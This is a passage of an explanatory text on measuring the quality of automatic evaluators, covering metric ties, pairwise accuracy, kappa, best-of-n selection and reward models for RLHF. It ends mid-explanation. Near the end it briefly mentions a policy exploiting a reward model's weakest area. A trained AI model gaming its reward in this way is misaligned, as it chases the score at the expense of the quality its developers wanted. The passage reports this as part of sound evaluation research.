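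The loophole had already affected real results. MaTESe came first on the 2022 English-to-German data under the variant the workshop used that year, but its average covered only 773 texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher (0.296 against 0.281). Under an older variant, which counts every tie by the metric as a mistake, MaTESe came 14th. Breaking all its ties at random would have raised that score from −0.46 to about 0.15, although random numbers add no information about quality.

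Deutsch, Foster and Freitag propose to count the pairs that the evaluator gets right, including ties:

Pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ties correctly predicted) / all pairs

This alone would be unfair to metrics such as COMET-22, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score. The researchers therefore added a step called tie calibration, which treats two outputs as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold ε. A program tries every score difference in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For evaluator R, an ε of 0.03 makes all 15 pairs correct. For Q, no threshold gets more than 10 right, because its scores for the perfect translations are as far apart as its scores for the faulty ones. With tie calibration, MaTESe came fourth on the 2022 data.

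An evaluator that calls every pair a tie can score well above zero on calibrated accuracy, because it is right whenever the experts gave equal scores. In DiIanni and Deutsch's comparison, such an evaluator scored 0.429. BLEU did barely better, at 0.431, and the best metric reached 0.542. Tie calibration also chooses its threshold, ε, on the same data that it uses for the test. A developer who plans to use such a threshold should choose it on one set of outputs and measure accuracy on another.

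### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of differences, as it does at the system level. The usual per-prompt Pearson correlation reflects their size, but only within each prompt. If one answer to a prompt has a trivial error and the rest are perfect, that error determines the prompt's correlation, and the prompt counts as much as any other.

DiIanni and Deutsch's alternative is Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program subtracts one evaluator score from the other (Δx) and does the same with the expert's scores (Δy). It then calculates a single correlation over the pairs from all prompts:

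PDP = Σ ΔxΔy / √(Σ Δx² × Σ Δy²)

If every prompt has the same number of answers, this equals the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation left after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. Two invented prompts with two answers each show how it differs from the other measures.

| | Expert's scores | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 99 and 100 | 91 and 90 |
| Prompt 2 | 20 and 90 | 30 and 80 |

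The evaluator is wrong about a difference of 1 point and right about a difference of 70. Its pairwise accuracy is 50% and its average per-prompt correlation is 0, but its PDP is above 0.99 because PDP gives more weight to larger differences. This weighting also makes PDP sensitive to extreme cases. If the evaluator reversed the two scores on prompt 2 but was right about 50 pairs with a difference of 1 point each, its PDP would be −0.97.

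Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding how much more a serious error should count than a small one. DiIanni and Deutsch tested this with artificial metrics, each of which reported every expert-marked error of one type and nothing else. Pairwise accuracy tended to favour metrics that caught frequent types of error, while PDP tended to favour metrics that caught heavily penalised types. The rank correlation between a metric's result and the average penalty for its type of error was 0.74 under PDP and 0.30 under accuracy.

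The choice also changed the ranking of one baseline, which came sixth of 26 by calibrated accuracy and 16th by PDP. This baseline reads the translation without the source text, so it can notice clumsy writing but not a fluent mistranslation. The PDP ranking is therefore more useful to a publisher who worries about mistranslated facts.

### Twelve measures compared

Gao, Hu and colleagues tested 12 correlation measures, which combined the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients with four ways of grouping the scores (the three above and averaging by system). They used six datasets, covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text generated from data. They applied the measures to 32 metrics, 18 of which were OpenAI models with various prompts and settings. No two measures ranked the metrics in exactly the same order, and changing the grouping usually made more difference than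 changing the coefficient.

The researchers tested how well each measure can tell two metrics apart, using the average p-value of a test for a difference between them. They also tested how stable each measure's ranking of the metrics is by splitting the prompts at random into two halves 1,000 times, ranking the metrics on each half, and comparing the two rankings with Kendall's tau. The table gives their results for Pearson's coefficient, which did best in every grouping.

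| Grouping | Average p-value (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Per prompt | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Per system | 0.168 | 0.653 |

Gao, Hu and colleagues conclude that the pooled Pearson correlation is the best measure overall. That holds for the two properties they tested, but neither property shows whether a measure tests the right thing. A pooled correlation could very consistently reward an evaluator for guessing which prompts are hard, as it did for the baseline that never reads the translation. Moving from pooled to per-prompt correlation reduces stability by only 0.006, a small loss for a developer who has to choose between answers to the same prompt.

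### Agreement by chance

For evaluators that return labels instead of scores, Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected if the evaluator and the experts assigned their labels independently, each at their usual frequency. The safety classifier described earlier agreed with experts on 91% of 200 outputs. It flagged 19% of them, and the experts found 20% harmful, so pₑ is 0.19 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.80, or 0.686. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686), or 0.71. The program that flags nothing agreed with the experts on 80% of the outputs, but its kappa is 0.

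Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated agreement rates and kappas for 21 LLM judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its agreement rate.

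The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B or tie), but at that level an 85% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap more likely arises because their agreement rate leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Suppose people call a quarter of comparisons ties and divide the rest evenly between A and B, and a judge never declares a tie. If the judge is right on 85% of the remaining comparisons, it agrees with people on 64% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.42. Low kappas on MT-Bench may therefore partly reflect judges picking a winner where people saw none. This matters more to a developer who wants to know whether two answers are equally good than to one who must pick an answer anyway.

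Results on one benchmark also poorly predicted results on another. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise which of two answers is objectively correct. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

Another common check is to run a judge several times on the same comparisons, but this can be as misleading as raw agreement. Norman and colleagues did this and measured how well the verdicts matched, with 1 for a perfect match. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 on JudgeBench, but it was consistently repeating an error, because it changed its verdict in 37% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. On MT-Bench, it had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it (0.992) and also the largest position bias, measured as how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from one half.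 Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the same pattern. A developer should therefore test a judge with the answers in both orders, even if its verdicts seem consistent in one order.

### When more than one label is reasonable

All of these measures assume that each output has one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why it may not. An instruction can be ambiguous because the context is missing, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

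*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters must pick one label although they find several reasonable. In an invented example, 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 30 are toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Experts see both readings of the 30 but call them all harmless when they have to choose. Judge J also sees both readings but calls the 30 toxic. Judge K sees only the harmless reading. J therefore agrees with the experts on 70% of the comments and K on 100%.

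A website that wants to block any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic should nonetheless use J. When asked for every label that could apply, J would find all 50 such comments, while K would find 20. The experts' forced choices cannot show this, because many patterns of reasonable labels lead to the same choices.

Guerdan and colleagues studied this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the relevance of summaries. For each item, they prompted each judge ten times for one label and, separately, for every reasonable label. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so they simulated the missing answers by varying the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of probabilities from the judges, which differed widely. For the fluency of summaries, for example, the probability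 ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

They then used various agreement measures to choose a judge, and tested it on two practical tasks: making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, and estimating what share of outputs has a property. In the published results for nine judges, measures based on forced choices picked judges that did up to 31% worse than those picked using all reasonable labels. In an earlier version with eight judges, forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first at rating toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. Under one simulated set of human answers, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

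The 31% is a worst case based on simulated human answers. The simulation used the same probability for every item in a task, although some items are surely more ambiguous than others. The study shows that the choice of judge can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The remedies take fairly little effort. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every label that applies. Developers who already have forced choices can collect both a forced choice and all applicable labels for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

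### Does human disagreement excuse a weak evaluator?

Defenders of a low-scoring evaluator often reply that people disagree too, so no evaluator could do much better. They are partly right, and the limit can be calculated. If two experts' ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the highest correlation any evaluator can be expected to reach with one expert is the square root of the correlation between the two. In Kulesza and Shieber's data, two judges' ratings of translated sentences had a correlation of 0.46, so the limit is √0.46, or about 0.68.

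This limit is higher than the agreement between the experts themselves. An evaluator free of random error can match one expert better than a second expert does, so an evaluator that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another could still improve. Correcting roughly for noise in the ratings would raise BLEU's correlation on those sentences from 0.25 to at most 0.25/0.68, or 0.37, which is still poor for judging single sentences.

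Norman and colleagues' results also support part of the reply. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the answers are checkable. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47 on MT-Bench but 0.28 on JudgeBench. The two judges looked almost equally good on MT-Bench, so relying on its labels would miss a real weakness in Llama and understate Opus's ability to recognise correct answers.

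The choice of measure also affects how close an evaluator seems to human performance. DiIanni and Deutsch treated two further rounds of expert ratings of the 2023 English-to-German translations as if they were metrics. These ranked fifth and eighth by calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second by PDP. One explanation is that experts agree about serious errors and differ over minor ones, which affect accuracy more than they affect PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch take the result as evidence for PDP, assuming that experts rate translations better than metrics do. These data can't settle the question for someone who doubts that assumption.

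If noisy labels were the whole explanation, we might expect people and LLM judges to struggle with the same outputs. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries, which eight people and 17 open models had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated. They counted a case as hard if the actual ratings were far from the predictions.

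The models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, but the correlation between how hard each case was for the models and for people was only about 0.15. Judging consistency with the article was much harder for the models, with 75% of cases counting as hard for them and 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, at 57% compared with 35% for the models. An evaluator's errors on factual consistency are therefore unlikely to reflect only human uncertainty.

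The same study shows how much labels can matter. When Cong and colleagues compared the seven largest models with all eight people, the rank correlation for quality was 0.41. Leaving out the five crowdworkers and comparing the same models with only the three experts raised it to 0.69. The correlation for hardness stayed low, at 0.09. Some of that may be noise, because each case's hardness is estimated from only a few ratings. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges may struggle with different cases.

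Developers can check how much of the evaluator's measured error comes from the labels by having several experts rate the same outputs independently. They can then compare both the evaluator and one expert with the average of the other experts' ratings. Counting the evaluator's errors on outputs where every expert agreed also helps, since disagreement among experts cannot explain those errors. These outputs tend to be easier, so the evaluator's error rate on them will usually be lower than in actual use.

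## Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. Only differences between those answers can affect the choice. Suppose an evaluator gives four answers to an easy prompt 91, 90, 90 and 90, and four answers to a hard prompt 31, 30, 30 and 30. The developer keeps the first answer both times, and would still do so if every score on the hard prompt were 60 points higher. The lower scores may correctly reflect the second prompt's difficulty, but that doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Scores that track prompt difficulty do raise the pooled correlation, which is how a metric that doesn't use the translation could beat BLEU on that measure in DiIanni and Deutsch's comparison.

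### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses two measures of how good the choices are. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks the best answer. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the evaluator achieves:

Recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random)

The three terms are the average quality, over all prompts, of the answers the evaluator chose, of answers picked at random, and of the best answers available.

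In the paper's example, four answers to a prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.74. An evaluator that gives all four the same score also chooses at random, so its choice has the same expected quality. The second and fourth rows of this table are not in the paper.

| What the evaluator does | Expected quality | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
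|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best answer | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Ties the best two at the top | 0.80 | 50% | 37% |
| Ties all four | 0.74 | 25% | 0% |
| Picks the second-best | 0.70 | 0% | −27% |

Top-1 accuracy counts every miss equally, while recovery depends on how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one. If four answers had qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.40 and 0.40, an evaluator that picked the second-best would have a top-1 accuracy of 0% but a recovery of 96%.

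### A judge that tracked prompts better than answers

Landesberg tested an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
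| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with equal scores | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The judge achieved about a fifth of the possible gain, and its top-1 accuracy was not far above the roughly 25% expected from random choice. A developer who saw only its correlation of 0.47 might still think it good enough to choose answers.

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference labels and 74% in the judge's scores. By the covariance formula given earlier, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. A judge whose scores were random within each prompt would still have a correlation of about 0.41, and one that matched the reference labels perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63.

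In a simple model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ. Suppose quality and score both follow a bell curve within each prompt, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality is then ρ times the score, plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The remainder still averages zero for the highest-scoring answer, so that answer's expected quality is ρ times the expected highest score. Because scores and qualities have the same distribution, the expected highest score equals the expected quality of the best answer. For four answers this is 1.03, so a judge with a ρ of 0.27 gains about 0.28 standard deviations out of a possible 1.03.

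The model predicts a recovery of 27%, but the judge reached only 21%. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. When two scores differed, the judge gave the better answer the higher score in 67.6% of cases. Counting each tie as half right lowers this figure to 55.2%.

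Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) independently proved the same relation in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* and tested it on video generators. On held-out data, the correlation between scores and quality within a set of candidates explained 63% of the variation in recovery. They also found that generating more candidates may not help. Going from 4 to 16 videos per scene raised the quality of the best one by 9.23 points on a test of physical realism, but none of the three scores they tried reliably identified the better videos.

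The labels in the 5,000-prompt test are a serious limitation. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset and acknowledges that they are proxies for true quality. They may not come from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with GPT-5's scores as reference labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as judge, whereas the 2026 paper names GPT-5 as the judge. In one of the 2026 paper's smaller tests, on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring answers one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with its 21.0% in the main test. The data clearly show how a high overall correlation can hide poor choices, but the 21% is not a reliable estimate of how well GPT-5 picks the answers people would prefer.

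### When one model writes all the answers

Developers who use best-of-n usually draw all the answers from one model. Landesberg tried this in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very imprecise because the pilot was so small. The main test used 5,000 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval for recovery was about 2 points either way. With 24 prompts, the interval would be roughly 30 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish 2% from 21%.

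In larger tests by other researchers, selection also missed much of the possible gain. *Selecting or Solving?* had a model answer each question about a video eight times and asked stronger models to pick an answer. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 solutions to each of 192 programming problems and then compare them in pairs. Both tests have checkable answers, so recovery can be calculated from the published figures.

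| Test | Random answer correct | Chosen answer correct | At least one correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | 55.6% | 62.0% | 78.8% | 28% |
| Programming, all problems | 61% | 72% | 83% | 50% |
| Programming, hardest third | 11% | 23% | 50% | 31% |

The judge in the first row is GPT-5.6 Sol, the best that *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested. Its accuracy was only about 3 points higher than that of taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no judge and was correct 58.9% of the time.

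In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges on sets of ten answers from one model. They measured gains over the answer the model gives when it always takes the most likely next word, which is a harder baseline to beat than random choice. The best judge recovered 18% of the possible gain, and four of the ten did worse than always keeping the baseline answer. On mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat taking the most common answer. These judges had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old, but the more recent results above show that the problem persists.

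### Easy comparisons flatter a judge

The Chatbot Arena data also contain a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had deliberately made unhelpful, and including it made the same judge look far better.

| Candidates | Overall correlation | Right when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the unhelpful answer | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

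The average rose because the judge was right on 98.2% of the comparisons with the unhelpful answer. It was no better than before at choosing among the four similar answers.

Even recovery can mislead when the candidates include an obviously bad answer. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth answer with a quality of 0.20. An evaluator that rejects it but ties the other four still has an expected quality of 0.74, as before. But random choice now averages 0.63, so recovery rises from 0% to 41%. A developer should therefore measure recovery on candidates that are as similar to one another as those in actual use.

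The same mistake can lead a developer to choose the wrong evaluator. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared two ways of choosing a model to check statements about videos. One used false statements that merely denied an event, and the other used false statements that closely matched the content of true ones. When the chosen models picked the best of five answers about 400 videos, the model chosen using denials was right about 48% of the time and the other about 53%.

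RewardBench has a similar weakness. According to Zhou and colleagues, the two answers in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored only about 4 points below its 70-billion-parameter version on the benchmark. But when both chose among answers from the same model, the smaller judge recovered 4% of the possible gain and the larger one 18%.

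### Five judges compared

Landesberg also ran five judges on 500 of the prompts, using the four similar answers.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
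| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2's large lead may be partly due to the labels, if they came from the closely related GPT-5.

Overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery, whereas within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who picked a judge by overall correlation would have picked the best one here. But a developer could go wrong by using overall correlation to estimate how much a judge will help, or by comparing correlations from different datasets. In the 24-prompt pilot, GPT-4.1-mini had a higher overall correlation than in this table (0.70 against 0.56) but a much lower recovery.

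Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, because a judge at that level recovers about half of the possible gain. The two judges closest to that value recovered 44% and 48%. The threshold is only a rough guide, since the same calculation gives 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, while the main judge recovered only 21% at 0.27.

### Scoring answers one at a time or comparing them

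Single-answer grading, also called pointwise judging, often produces ties, whereas a pairwise judge has to look for a difference between the answers. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), about half of the pointwise judgments on pairs of programs ended in a tie.

Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, with the same judge.

| Method | Ties | Right, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
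| Pointwise | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

On pairs where the pointwise scores tied but the reference labels differed, the pairwise judge was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show. The recovery figures need careful interpretation because both equal twice the accuracy minus 1, which suggests that the calculation weighted every pair equally, however large the gap in quality. About 500 of the pairs also included the unhelpful answer, which made the task easier.

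With four candidates, the results conflict. Combining the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of these prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs. When Landesberg ran a full round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair, that method did worse than pointwise scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise recovery | Round-robin recovery | Round-robin with as many tokens as pointwise |
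|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full round-robin lost despite using more than twice as many tokens, so token use alone cannot explain this result. Chance might explain it, because scaling up the uncertainty of the 5,000-prompt test suggests a margin of error of about 16 points either way for 100 prompts and 25 points for 40. However, using the same prompts for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

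Most independent tests favour pairwise judging. Zhou, Chai and colleagues found that it was right on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 59% for pointwise scoring. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found it usually better for choosing among ten answers, but a round-robin takes 45 comparisons, while pointwise scoring takes ten ratings. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of comparisons by first comparing every answer a few times and then concentrating on pairs with similar scores so far. On programming and mathematics problems, this method beat pointwise scoring by up to 10 points with the same number of model calls. That result is better evidence than the two small round-robin tests, though it comes from tasks with checkable answers. On a test covering many subjects, the whole method of Zhou, Chai and colleagues, which also rewrites answers after comparing them, seemed to help in fields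 with checkable answers and hurt in subjective ones.

The question put to the judge also matters. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had models write eight answers to each problem and tried three ways of choosing one. In the first, five judges each approved or rejected every answer on one aspect, such as its logic. In the second, a judge compared two answers at a time and voted five times on which was better overall. The third compared two answers at a time, aspect by aspect. The third method did best in all ten tests, and the second did worse than the first in nine. When GPT-5.2 answered competition mathematics problems, for example, separate approvals got 36.6% right, overall comparison 31.2% and aspect-by-aspect comparison 39.8%. The third method can use about four times as many input tokens as the first, so a developer should compare methods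 at equal cost.

### Breaking ties and recalibrating scores

A finer scale would probably not remove many ties. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, so the real judge's ties more likely arose because it gave most answers the same few scores.

Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) proposes an approach that needs less computation, which averages the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the most likely score.

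A developer could also send some prompts to a better judge. One way to choose them is to ask the first judge for a confidence interval around each score and send the prompts with the widest intervals. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the better judge, this captured 26% of the possible benefit, compared with only 5% for sending the prompts where the top answer had the smallest lead.

Recalibration converts scores to the scale of the reference labels, for example by lowering all scores if the judge is too generous. If the conversion keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot change which answer comes first. Across the five judges, such conversions raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% but barely changed recovery (−0.3 points). Also accounting for answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties. But it made the judges less accurate on pairs whose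 scores differed, so length was a poor guide to quality.

### Four levels of validity

Because recalibration can correct a system's average without improving any choice between answers, Landesberg distinguishes four levels of validity.

| Level | What it means | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation validity | Scores agree with the reference labels over the whole dataset | Good ranking of answers to one prompt |
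| Level validity | System averages are right after recalibration | Good ranking of answers to one prompt |
| Directional validity | Scores and quality rise together within prompts | A large gain from best-of-n |
| Decision validity | Recovery and top-1 accuracy are high | An explanation of why |

Level validity corresponds to the accuracy of the average. None of the levels guarantees another, even though the last two seem closely linked. Suppose five answers have qualities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an evaluator scores them 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The evaluator picks the best answer, so its recovery is 100%, but it ranks the other four backwards, so the correlation between its scores and the qualities is 0.

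## Training a model on an evaluator's scores

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model on an evaluator's scores, so that each single answer tends to be better. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one.
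2. The policy writes answers to a set of training prompts.
3. The reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with the updated policy.

The goal of training in step 1 is to minimise the penalty log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)) over all pairs. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

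Step 4 usually relies on a policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that these algorithms try to maximise as

Average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

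Developers had good reason to expect accurate reward models to produce good policies. If a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always improves the average answer. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs also takes far less compute than a full training run for every candidate reward model. Benchmarks such as RewardBench therefore rank reward models by accuracy.

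### Policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They define policy regret as the quality a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward model instead of the true standard of quality. Among policies with the same KL divergence from the start,

Policy regret = (best quality − achieved quality) / (best quality − worst quality)

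Nobody can find the best possible policy, so in practice they calculate a simpler ratio:

Share of gain kept = (quality after training on the reward model − starting quality) / (quality after training on the true standard − starting quality)

Suppose a policy starts at a quality of 50 and would reach 70 if trained on the true standard. If training on the reward model raises its quality to 65, the policy achieves 75% of the possible gain. If its quality instead falls to 45, the share is −25%. This share is the training counterpart of recovery in best-of-n.

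Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. To have a known standard, they treated each reward model in turn as correct and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of gain kept under best-of-n, but only 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Real reward models may be even less predictable, because randomly reversed labels don't teach a reward model a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

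### Tests with other reward models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. For each of three qualities (relevance, factuality and completeness), they trained reward models for different numbers of steps to vary their accuracy. The relevance models, for example, ranged from 49% to 69% accuracy.

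The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Chen and colleagues evaluated the finished policies with three other reward models, which were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate. The best reward models used for training were 69%, 77% and 70% accurate, so the evaluation models were hardly more accurate. The study also covers only one dataset and one reward model design.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made a larger comparison of best-of-n and training. Most questions in their benchmark have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a random choice scores 25%. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one model on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

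The benchmark was much worse at predicting training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained on the same preference data by another method averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as that version. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor training results, but above that level a higher score made little difference.

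Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, often failed to improve Tulu, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model. Policies also did worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

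In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and had users judge them on Chatbot Arena, collecting 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 1216 and the original model 1178. Four copies scored slightly below the original, though those differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements of a reward model had predicted these scores. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 chatbots, so it can test how well a reward model judges individual answers and how well it ranks systems. The best predictor was the share of votes that a reward model got right. How well it ranked the 20 chatbots was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the policy it trained, so choosing a reward model for its system-level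 validity would not have helped.

A reward model's accuracy on its weakest types of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome among these reward models, which had all scored well on that benchmark.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine reward models. The 95% interval around PPE's headline correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Trying many measurements also makes the best one look better than it is.

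The training method may also explain why accuracy did so well. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 answers from the original model, and the researchers paired the top answer with another chosen by rank. Only the order of the scores affected the result, whereas in policy-gradient training the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

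### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of policy-gradient training also depends on the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers the policy tends to write to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers to that prompt drawn at random from the policy.

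In a made-up example of this effect, a policy starts with three equally likely answers, and their average quality is 0.5.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Average quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | | |
| Reward model P | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.503 |
| Reward model Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.600 |

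The policy stores a number, called a logit, for each answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^logit. A simple policy-gradient step changes each logit by

Learning rate × the answer's probability × (its reward − the average reward)

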